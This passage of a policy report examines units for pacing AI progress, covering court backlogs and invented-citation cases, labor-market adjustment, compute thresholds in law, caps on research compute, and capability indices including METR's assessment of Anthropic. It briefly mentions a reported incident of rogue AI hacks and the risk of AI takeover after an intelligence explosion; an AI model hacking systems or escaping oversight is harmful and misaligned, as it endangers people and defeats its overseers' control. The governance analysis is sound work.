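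Courts also can't easily grow when more cases arrive. The number of district judgeships was 677 in every year from 2021 to 2026, and only Congress can add more. In the year to June 2026, filings of all kinds rose by 18.8%, to 458,756. The courts closed about 65,000 fewer cases than they received, and the number of pending cases rose from 513,303 to 573,133. Judging from these figures, AI doesn't appear to be the main reason, but any cases it does add will go into the same backlog.

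### One copyright case from start to finish

*Bartz v. Anthropic* is among the first big AI copyright cases to reach a final judgment. Gocher writes in *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors’ Class Action Lawsuit* that the case began on August 19, 2024, when three authors sued Anthropic for using pirated copies of their books to train its Claude models.

In June 2025, ten months after the filing, Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on copyrighted books is fair use, which doesn't require the authors' permission. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge’s Approval*, Alsup left a jury to decide claims that Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies. The two sides settled for $1.5 billion before a jury heard those claims. Alsup postponed a decision on the deal, then gave it preliminary approval on September 25, 2025.

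Approving a settlement for a large class of authors took longer than reaching the fair-use ruling. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) mentions a hearing on May 14, 2026, and submissions from 54 class members. The Authors Guild notes that the court entered final judgment on July 20, 2026, ten and a half months after the settlement. That was 23 months after the authors sued. Several people have since appealed, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

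Twenty-three months is quick for a case of this size, but it understates the lag. Anthropic began downloading pirated books in 2021, so the final judgment came about five years after the conduct began. The case also resolved fewer legal questions than its size suggests. One district judge's view of fair use doesn't bind other judges, and because the parties settled, no appeals court reviewed it. Dozens of similar lawsuits were pending in September 2025, and the courts' response to AI training is still incomplete.

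### Invented citations

Another kind of AI case reached the courts sooner because it arises from court filings themselves. Language models sometimes invent court decisions, and lawyers and people who represent themselves have been citing them in filings. Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. One of the earliest is *Mata v. Avianca*, from June 2023. Two lawyers had cited at least six decisions that did not exist and stood by them when the court asked about them, and the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

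| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date | Doubling time over that period |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 10, 2025 | 206 | – | – |
| May 17, 2026 | 1,455 | 4.0 | 3.6 months |
| October 10, 2026 | 2,184 | 5.0 | 8.2 months |

The July figure comes from NPR (2025), and the October figure from Vaquill, a legal software company, which counts 1,492 of the cases as American. Courts have to deal with new cases, not the running total, and new cases were arriving slightly faster than before, even though the doubling time alone would suggest that the problem was fading. The counts are rough. Charlotin told NPR that there are probably many more cases than the database contains, and some of the growth may come from more people looking for them.

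Five cases a day worldwide is very few compared with the roughly 980 civil cases filed daily in US district courts alone, but each one makes extra work for a judge. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a ruling by Judge Linda Kevins of New York that such errors waste the time and money of the court and the other side, and may harm the reputation of judges whose names appear on bogus opinions. Judges have mostly responded one case at a time, with fines and compulsory courses. General rules came later. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a 2026 change to one state's court rules, about three years after *Mata*, that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist.

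The count rose more than tenfold while AI models were getting better at nearly everything. The number of these cases that reach a court depends on how many people use AI to write legal documents and how carefully they check the results. Capping the capabilities of the best model would have done little to reduce that number, since models from 2023 were already good enough to cause the problem.

### How slowly workers adjust

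A labor market responds through the separate decisions of many employers and workers. Employers change whom they hire, and workers then look for other jobs, retrain, move or give up. They experience AI as a change in demand for particular occupations, and usually have no reason to care which model caused it.

The best-known evidence on how long such adjustment takes comes from the surge in Chinese exports to the United States in the 1990s and 2000s. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared local areas whose industries competed heavily with Chinese goods to areas whose industries did not. It attributed about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing employment from 1990 to 2007 to this competition.

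Economists had generally expected displaced workers to find other work or move away within a few years. Autor, Dorn and Hanson found in *The China Shock* (2016) that wages and labor force participation stayed low and unemployment stayed high in the affected areas for at least a decade after the shock began. In *On the Persistence of the China Shock* (2021), they found that employment rates and incomes in the hardest-hit of these areas had still not recovered by 2019, although the surge in imports had leveled off around 2010.

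*Places versus People* (2025), a later paper by the three economists and two colleagues, reports that the number of jobs in the affected areas recovered after 2010, mostly because people who had been too young to work during the shock took jobs in services such as health care and retail. Few of the recovered jobs went to the manufacturing workers who had lost theirs. The paper calls this adjustment generational, which for those workers means a lag as long as a career.

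Another study by several of the same economists estimates that up to 2.4 million jobs were lost from 1999 to 2011. That is about 200,000 a year, which is small in a country where employers hire around 5 million people every month. The damage lasted so long because the losses fell on the same towns and the same kinds of worker at the same time, which a national count of lost jobs would not have shown.

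It isn't clear how well the comparison carries over to AI. The office jobs that AI can do are spread over many cities, and the people in them tend to have more education and savings than factory workers, which should help them adjust. But a factory worker in 2005 could see that nursing was safe from Chinese imports. If AI improves at many kinds of work at once, people may retrain for an occupation that is about to shrink too.

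### Measuring change in the mix of jobs

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, tracks whether AI is changing which jobs Americans do. It uses an index of dissimilarity. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the share of workers in occupation *i* at time *t*, the index is

*D*(*t*) = ½ × Σ |*s*ᵢ(*t*) − *s*ᵢ(0)|,

where the sum runs over all occupations and time 0 is the starting date. Suppose that 60% of workers are clerks and 40% are nurses, and that some years later the shares are 50% each. The two differences are 10 points each, so *D* is 10%, which is the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the original mix. Halving the sum avoids counting each switch twice.

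The Lab starts the clock in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and compares the result with the same number of months after computers began to spread in the 1980s and the internet in the 1990s. Unlike most measures of AI, the index can therefore be compared with past changes that people lived through. In an article on the first 33 months, Brookings describes a mostly stable labor market. The mix had changed about one percentage point more than at the same stage of the internet's spread, and part of that shift had begun before ChatGPT came out. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Lab still considered anxiety about AI and jobs largely speculative.

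The newest results were similar. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reported in June 2026 that AI's effect on employment had been modest and in line with that of earlier technologies. Turnover among occupations and the length of unemployment in the most exposed jobs remained stable.

The index would not change if half the country's clerks lost their jobs to AI and an equal number of new clerks found work elsewhere. It also doesn't register lower wages or changes in what clerks do all day, and it may be slow to show effects on people looking for their first job. Economists still disagree about whether AI is affecting first-time job seekers. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among the most AI-exposed new graduates, while *The Early Impacts of AI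 on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no spike in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026.

The speed at which demand for an occupation falls affects how many workers lose their jobs. Suppose careers last 40 years and workers' ages are evenly spread, so that 2.5% of the original workforce retires each year. If demand falls by a quarter over ten years, employers can stop hiring and rely on retirements to shrink the workforce. Nobody is laid off, but a decade of graduates has to find other work, which is why young people would be affected first. If demand falls by the same amount in a single year, 2.5% of the workforce retires and employers lay off another 22.5%. Real workers also change occupations voluntarily, so an actual occupation could shrink somewhat faster than 2.5% a year without layoffs.

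### Events, cases and jobs

The natural unit is therefore the event for a legislature, the case for a court, and the number of jobs changed per year for a labor market. All three are counts with a true zero, so a law could in principle cap any of them. But they measure outcomes, which creates problems of control and timing.

The counts also need weights before they say much about the burden on an institution.

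| Institution | Natural unit | What a plain count misses |
|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Salient events per year | How visible the harm is, and how many other issues are competing for attention |
| Court | New cases per year | How much work each case takes, and whether it raises a new question |
| Labor market | Jobs changed per year | How far the changes fall on the same places and the same kinds of worker |

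The federal courts already weight their cases by how long each type usually takes a judge. They publish this weighted count alongside the plain number of filings, and it rose from 511 to 584 per judgeship in the year to June 2026. Legislatures have no comparable weights for events, and nobody could have assigned one to the *Exxon Valdez* spill before it happened.

Legislatures, courts and labor markets also respond to AI at different stages. A laboratory accident can alarm a legislature before the model is on sale, while a related case may not reach a court for another two years. Invented citations in court filings filled a database without any layoffs, and a company could replace thousands of clerks without breaking a law or making the national news. A pacing rule can't be tied equally well to all three institutions, so choosing its unit also means choosing which one it protects most.

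## Training compute and the share of compute spent on research

Lawmakers have built more AI rules around training compute than around any other measure of a model, even though it is far removed from anything that judges, legislators or workers notice. They chose it mainly because a developer knows the figure before training starts and would have trouble hiding it. But training compute has become a worse guide to capability as algorithms have improved. Some supporters of pacing now want to limit the share of their compute that companies spend on research, regardless of the size of any training run.

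### How to count a training run

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares a model's training compute, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP), to the distance a car has traveled. A chip's performance, in FLOP per second, corresponds to the car's speed.

Someone who knows the hardware can multiply the number of chips by their top speed, by the fraction of that speed they reach in practice, and by the length of the run. For example, 25,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 90 days, perform about 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone who knows the model can use the approximation

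*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of tokens (pieces of words) in the training text. For each token, a parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four when the training process corrects it. A model with 400 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens therefore needs about 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An auditor can make both estimates, and a large gap between them suggests that some record is wrong.

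The law journal article gives further reasons why compute appeals to regulators. Nobody can train a model without it. Large runs cost millions of dollars and need specialized chips, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. Models get better at predicting text fairly smoothly as compute increases, though practical skills can appear suddenly. Early versions of GPT-3, for instance, could barely do arithmetic, but performance jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP.

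There is no agreed standard for what to count as training compute. According to the article, most estimates cover only the final run of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, and leave out test runs and later training. Operations also differ in precision. Using shorter, less precise numbers roughly doubles how many operations a chip performs per second, and more than quadruples it on Nvidia's newest Rubin chips. If a rule counted every operation equally, a company that switched to shorter numbers would appear to be training on a much larger scale, even if its chips ran for the same number of hours.

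### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Threshold | Consequence of crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked in 2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP | The developer had to report to the federal government |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra duties, including evaluations and incident reports |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Incident reports, plus a public safety plan from developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
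| New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Duties similar to those in SB 53 |
| Draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | 10²⁴ FLOP for training, 10²³ for later training of an existing model | A ban |

The EU counts compute broadly, including compute used for fine-tuning and for generating artificial training data. SB 53 also includes later training. New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act with a test that included a model's training cost, then aligned the law with California's. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, and credits it with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) says all three state laws are about transparency, safety plans and incident reports.

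MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), is instead meant to halt dangerous advances while people keep using today's AI. It therefore sets the ceiling well below the compute that goes into current frontier models.

All five rules use thresholds. Under the American and European rules, a developer could go from 10²⁴ to 10²⁸ FLOP in a single year as long as it completed the required paperwork. MIRI's ban would stop such a jump, but it would also stop gradual growth past its threshold.

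### What a speed limit in FLOP would look like

A speed limit might read: "No developer may train a model with more than twice the compute of the largest model that anyone had trained a year earlier." FLOP can carry such a limit on multiples because they form a ratio scale. If the limit starts from a base *C*₀ and allows growth by a factor of *k* a year, the ceiling after *t* years is

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × *k*ᵗ.

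With a base of 10²⁶ FLOP in 2027 and *k* = 2, the ceiling would be 2 × 10²⁶ in 2028 and 8 × 10²⁶ in 2030. Calculating each ceiling from the 2027 base avoids the base drift that troubled the Federal Reserve.

The drafter also has to decide whose compute sets the base. If each company could only double its own largest run, the current leaders would stay ahead and a newcomer might need ten years to catch up. A common ceiling avoids this, but it lets a company far behind advance at any speed until it reaches the ceiling.

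*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for restrictions that adjust over time rather than a full pause, because a pause doesn't give people the most time at the levels of capability where they need it. One such restriction is a rising cap on compute, which would work well if a given amount of compute always produced the same capability.

### Growth in compute and algorithms

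The compute used to train notable and frontier models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024, according to research that the law journal article cites. Epoch AI wrote in 2025 that companies might keep up fivefold growth for another year or two by using more of their chips for training. It expected growth to slow after that because larger data centers take longer to build.

More recent figures describe companies' total compute, including what they use for research and to serve customers. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year. Worldwide, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

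Algorithms also improve, so each operation achieves more. Research cited in the law journal article found that these improvements had the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5-fold a year.

Effective compute combines the two kinds of growth. If *A* is how much more a developer's current methods achieve per operation than the methods of some base year, then

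*E* = *C* × *A*.

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the base year, when *A* = 1. A year later it trains another with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, using methods that are 3.5 times as efficient, so *E* = 2.8 × 10²⁶. Training compute has doubled, but matching the new model's capability with the old methods would have taken seven times the first model's compute. Both models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so SB 53 would not cover either.

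If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 17.5-fold. A speed limit on training compute restrains only the fivefold growth.

A fixed threshold weakens too, because it stays in place while the compute needed for any given capability falls.

| Years after the law is passed | Compute for a model that first took 10²⁶ FLOP, if efficiency doubles every nine months | The same, if efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year |
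|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 × 10²⁵ | 2.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |

Biden's order introduced the 10²⁶ figure in October 2023. At either rate, a model that needed that much compute then would have needed less than 10²⁵ by October 2026, which is below even the European threshold.

### McCandlish's disclosure

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, "including ones that have pushed the frontier of capabilities". According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), McCandlish then clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. A developer that trained a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 and kept up fivefold annual growth would have reached 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP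 by 2026, over twelve times the level most of those Claude models stayed under.

IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes the rest of the statement. McCandlish thinks that better algorithms produced much of the recent gain in capability, and that progress could speed up further as AI takes over algorithm research, even if training runs barely grow. McCandlish therefore thinks regulators should also look at what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

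The disclosure doesn't show that the largest runs have stopped growing. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that "most" doesn't rule out Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more compute. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods could produce an equally good model with a third of that. Outsiders have to guess because laboratories normally keep these numbers secret, but their guesses are weak evidence. Nesov's earlier estimate for another Claude model turned out to be several times too high, and a regulator without access to company records would presumably make similar mistakes.

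McCandlish also says that relying on 10²⁶ FLOP alone left the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident outside regulation. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law also restricts which harms a company must report, so compute may not have been the only reason the incident wasn't covered. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

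Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because the company believes it trains more efficiently. But efficiency gains of 2.5- to 3.5-fold a year would take about 22 to 30 months to cancel out a tenfold reduction.

Writing the rule in effective compute would correct for this, but someone would then have to measure *A*. Epoch AI uses its capability index and data on training compute to estimate how much of the improvement in models came from more compute and how much from greater efficiency. A regulator using this method would need to test models first, and the result would depend on how the index's scores are spaced. Companies can measure their own efficiency by training small models with old and new methods, but they have strong reasons to keep the results secret, and a speed limit would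 give them an incentive to understate *A*.

### Reinforcement learning and compute at the time of use

When pretraining took up nearly all the compute, leaving out later stages made little difference to the total. RL makes leaving them out harder to justify. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) explains that RL teaches models to solve science problems and write code, among other things. The model attempts tasks many times, and generating those attempts uses chips in much the same way as answering customers does. The formula *C* ≈ 6*ND* doesn't cover this work, so an auditor has to rely on records of what each chip was doing.

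RL also makes it harder to say when a model has become a new one, because a company can keep training an existing model in small installments, each far below any threshold. The EU adds up all the compute that goes into a model before deployment. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have treated a covered model as a new one once a developer had fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Models often get better results when they use more compute on a task, for instance by reasoning for longer or trying several approaches. The AI researcher Noam Brown, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #172* (2026), therefore wants laboratories to publish benchmark scores with the tokens, money or time each one took. Under a limit on training compute, a company could make up for a smaller training run by using more compute on each answer. Doing this for millions of customers would be expensive, but the company could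 afford it for a few thousand AI agents working on its own research.

A count of training compute also leaves out the experiments that lead to better algorithms. If a rule delays large training runs but not this research, companies accumulate improvements they have not yet used, which Lifland (2026) calls a "software overhang" in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*. Progress could jump once the government approves the next run, and China or others could steal the unused methods before then.

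### Capping the research share

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes into capabilities R&D, which includes experiments, data generation, training runs and the AI agents that help with them. It measures compute in GPU-hours, each equal to one hour of work by one AI chip, with a conversion rate between faster and slower chips. The cap depends on regular reports called verified compute allocation disclosures.

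Each company would log everything its chips do, including which person or AI agent started each job, which model and data it used, and whether the results feed into training. AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into categories. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check them. Even if a company's compute quadrupled every year, it would grow by only about 5% in two weeks, so regulators would have fairly current figures.

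Dean and Larsen illustrate the idea with an imaginary company before and after a cap of 20%:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Other R&D, including safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer conversations that the company later trains on also count as capabilities work. They bring the capabilities total to 66% before the cap and 20% after it.

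Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15% from January 2027 would add about a year before the intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in which AI systems improve AI. They think this is most likely too little to prevent AI from taking over, and would use the year to set up a more durable system. They say they aren't very confident in any given detail.

A cap on research's share of compute sets research back once but doesn't limit how fast compute can grow afterward. Lowering the share from 66% to 15% cuts research compute by a factor of 4.4. If the company's total compute grows fourfold a year, as Anthropic's spending does, 15% of the total will equal the old research budget after about 13 months. At OpenAI's threefold growth, it takes 16 months. After that, research compute grows past its old level as fast as the total does, unless the government tightens the cap.

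Unlike a limit on training runs, the cap slows the search for better algorithms, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task horizons.

### Deciding what counts as capabilities research

Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, because it is less likely to do something nobody asked for, but also makes it more useful for long research tasks. Dean and Larsen would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that a precise definition is hard to give.

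Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that reasonable experts can apply consistently and that still slows progress when companies relabel their work to get around it. They would exempt some activities, even though counting everything a company does as capabilities work would meet both conditions. The exemptions would let companies use their remaining compute for safety and keep power and information from staying inside the laboratories. In doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds up AI, and they would ignore activities that use very little compute.

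The exemption for small activities has a drawback, since a small experiment can lead to a large gain in efficiency. But researchers usually have to repeat a promising result at a larger scale before anyone relies on it, and that work would appear in the logs.

### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is that companies will cheat. Dean and Larsen agree that their basic method would not withstand strong pressure. A company could misclassify its research or move it to chips outside the audit, sometimes without lying outright. Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error to around 6%. If that means six percentage points, then under a 15% cap, a company that reported 15% might actually be using 21% of its compute for research, 40% more than allowed.

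backslashN worries that if frontier models need as little compute as McCandlish's disclosure suggests, groups with smaller, unmonitored clusters could soon build dangerous ones. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities turn out to need. Either way, a cap on a few known companies becomes less useful as more groups become able to replace them.

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticizes a longer-term international deal because of what could happen when it ends. If compute grows a hundredfold by 2033 while the deal holds progress back, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster, the explosion would be 25 times faster if the deal broke down then. A share cap carries a smaller version of this risk, because a company could move its chips back to research overnight. Lifland's argument partly addresses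 this risk, since a cap that also slows software research leaves fewer unused algorithms.

Some critics would rather restrict which models may assist research, but *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) rates compute caps as about as good or slightly better.

The source of the compute for safety research also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving compute from customers to safety research early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Among the rules Gan tested, also cutting capabilities research lowers that probability by at most one more percentage point. But taking compute from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, so it gives legislatures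 and courts no extra time to prepare.

### What institutions would notice

Electric utilities and local planning boards notice compute because they deal with new data centers. But they respond to a company's total compute, and a limit on training runs or on the share spent on research would not necessarily reduce that total.

A share cap could even make some of AI's effects on courts and labor markets arrive sooner. In Dean and Larsen's example, the compute for customers rises 2.7-fold, from 19% to 51% of the total. Companies would probably use it to offer cheaper or more generous access to their existing models. Courts could then see more filings with invented citations, and employers could automate more office work, even while a shortage of chips held back the next generation of models. The cap would give a legislature some time to prepare for much more capable AI, but clerical jobs might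 disappear faster in the near term.

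## Benchmark scores and capability indices

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. A limit on scores would apply to what models can do, so it would count gains from better algorithms that a cap on training compute would miss. But each benchmark covers only a limited range of difficulty, and AI models have been moving through those ranges quickly.

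### The range of a single test

Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests reasoning across many disciplines. Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) reported a best score of 8% on the full set of questions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2% by November 2026. Fable 5.2 had tools, so the comparison isn't exact, but the best score rose about 66 points in 22 months, or 36 points a year. Under a limit of ten points a year, no model could have reached 74% until 2031.

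If scores kept rising by 36 points a year, the remaining 26 points would last less than nine months. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models all score too close to the maximum for the scores to distinguish them. The exam's makers have since released a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% in October. A law that named the original exam would soon need amending, and ten points on the new version might represent a different amount of progress than ten points on the original.

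Benchmarks can also fail to distinguish between models at the bottom of the range. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that the early language models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, although GPT-2 was much the better model. The usable range can also be narrower than 0 to 100. Guessing gets 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%.

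Between these extremes, a gain of ten points can mean quite different things:

| Change in score | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | Double | Fall by 11% |
| 50% to 60% | Rise by 20% | Fall by 20% |
| 90% to 100% | Rise by 11% | Disappear |

Which of these matters most depends on the work. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts an autopilot, which is useless until it almost never makes a mistake, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success is valuable. For a laboratory that can easily check a model's ideas, raising the success rate from 10% to 20% doubles the number of good ones. For the autopilot, only the last few points matter, and a rule that limits gains to ten points a year would allow all of them at once.

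### Joining benchmarks into an index

A capability index gets around the limited range by combining many benchmarks, so that easy ones separate weak models and hard ones separate strong models. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which uses the method that Ho and colleagues, mostly researchers at Epoch AI, developed with funding from Google DeepMind. Its central formula is

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

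where

- *C* is the model's capability,
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as capability,
- *α* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases,
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%.

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Solving the formula for capability gives

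*C* = *D* + ln(*p*/(1 − *p*))/*α*,

where *p* is the score.

Suppose Model A takes only an easy benchmark, with *D* = 1.5 and *α* = 2, and scores 80%. Model B takes only a hard benchmark, with *D* = 3 and *α* = 2, and scores 30%. Then

- *C* for Model A = 1.5 + ln(0.8/0.2)/2 ≈ 2.19,
- *C* for Model B = 3 + ln(0.3/0.7)/2 ≈ 2.58.

Model B is 0.38 units more capable despite its much lower score. Epoch publishes the index in points, which are smaller than the paper's units. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are 0.23 units apart in the paper and 4.4 points apart in the published index, so one unit is roughly 20 points, and Model B leads by about 8 points.

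The difficulties and slopes aren't known in advance, so Ho and colleagues estimated them together with the capabilities, choosing the values that best predicted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Models that were tested on several of the same benchmarks make it possible to place the rest on a common scale. The predicted scores stay the same if a constant is added to every capability and difficulty, or if all of them are multiplied by a positive number and the slopes are divided by it. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

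If the formula is right, a limit on yearly gains can be set in index units, because shifting and stretching are exactly the changes that an interval scale allows. The formula also shows that equal gains in raw score can correspond to different gains on the index. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 10% to 20% is a gain of 0.81 units, while a rise from 50% to 60% is a gain of only 0.41. Going from 90% to 99% is a gain of 2.4 units, and a score of 100% has no finite value on the index.

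### How fast the index has moved

According to Ho and colleagues, the best models were improving by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, or roughly 11 points on the published scale. If training compute stayed constant, better algorithms alone would add an estimated 0.3 units a year, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. At the central estimate, more than half of the progress would therefore continue under a freeze on the size of training runs.

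Ho and colleagues found a break in the trend around April 2024, when growth nearly doubled from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. Epoch AI later attributed a similar change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

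Ho and colleagues tested how soon a regulator would notice an acceleration by simulating benchmark results in which progress suddenly doubled in speed. With a moderate amount of noise, their method detected the change within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and up to 54% in the worst conditions. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. A law that automatically stopped training after each alarm would often stop it when progress had not accelerated.

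Checking a yearly limit would be difficult too. According to Epoch AI, o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released 11 months later, scored 154.0. That gap of 11.3 points would break a limit of ten. But Epoch gives an interval of 140.9 to 143.7 for o1 and 151.5 to 158.4 for Gemini 3 Pro, so the real gap could be anywhere from 7.8 to 17.5 points. Both scores are unlikely to be wrong by that much in opposite directions, but a company facing a fine would certainly argue that they could be.

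Scores also change when Epoch adds data and fits the formula again. A law would need to freeze one version of the index, or link each version to the one before it, as statistical agencies do when they change the basket of goods behind a price index.

### METR's reading of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) comes closest to measuring the current speed of AI progress in this unit. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks, from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed Anthropic's staff about fifteen times and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models.

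The assessment uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the index. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic calculates AECI from both internal and public benchmarks, so a point on it is not the same as a point on Epoch's index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose in a baseline period from March 2024 to October 2025.

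| Estimate | Speed relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analyzing the same scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. METR thought most of the alternative assumptions about that distribution fit the data about equally well. The overall judgment also applies only to well-specified tasks, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. Press coverage left out much of this. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) states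 simply that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The uncertainty matters more for some legal limits than for others. Every analysis in METR's range puts Anthropic above its former pace, so the company would violate a law that held it to that pace, whichever method the regulator chose. If the limit were one and a half times the former pace, whether Anthropic had violated it would depend on the method.

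METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, but readers can't check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it said this information could help other developers go faster. METR could describe the redacted material only in general terms, as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

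The published AECI figures are therefore only the part of the case that Anthropic allowed METR to show, and the full case may be stronger. But a company that can hide most of the evidence is in effect measuring its own pace. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two, the level that matters in its safety policy. Brinsa writes that METR used the private version of that report to calculate that one of the main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Access also depended on Anthropic's goodwill, and METR acknowledges that it could lose future access if it criticizes the redactions. A regulator would need a legal right to the data and a procedure for showing secret evidence to a judge.

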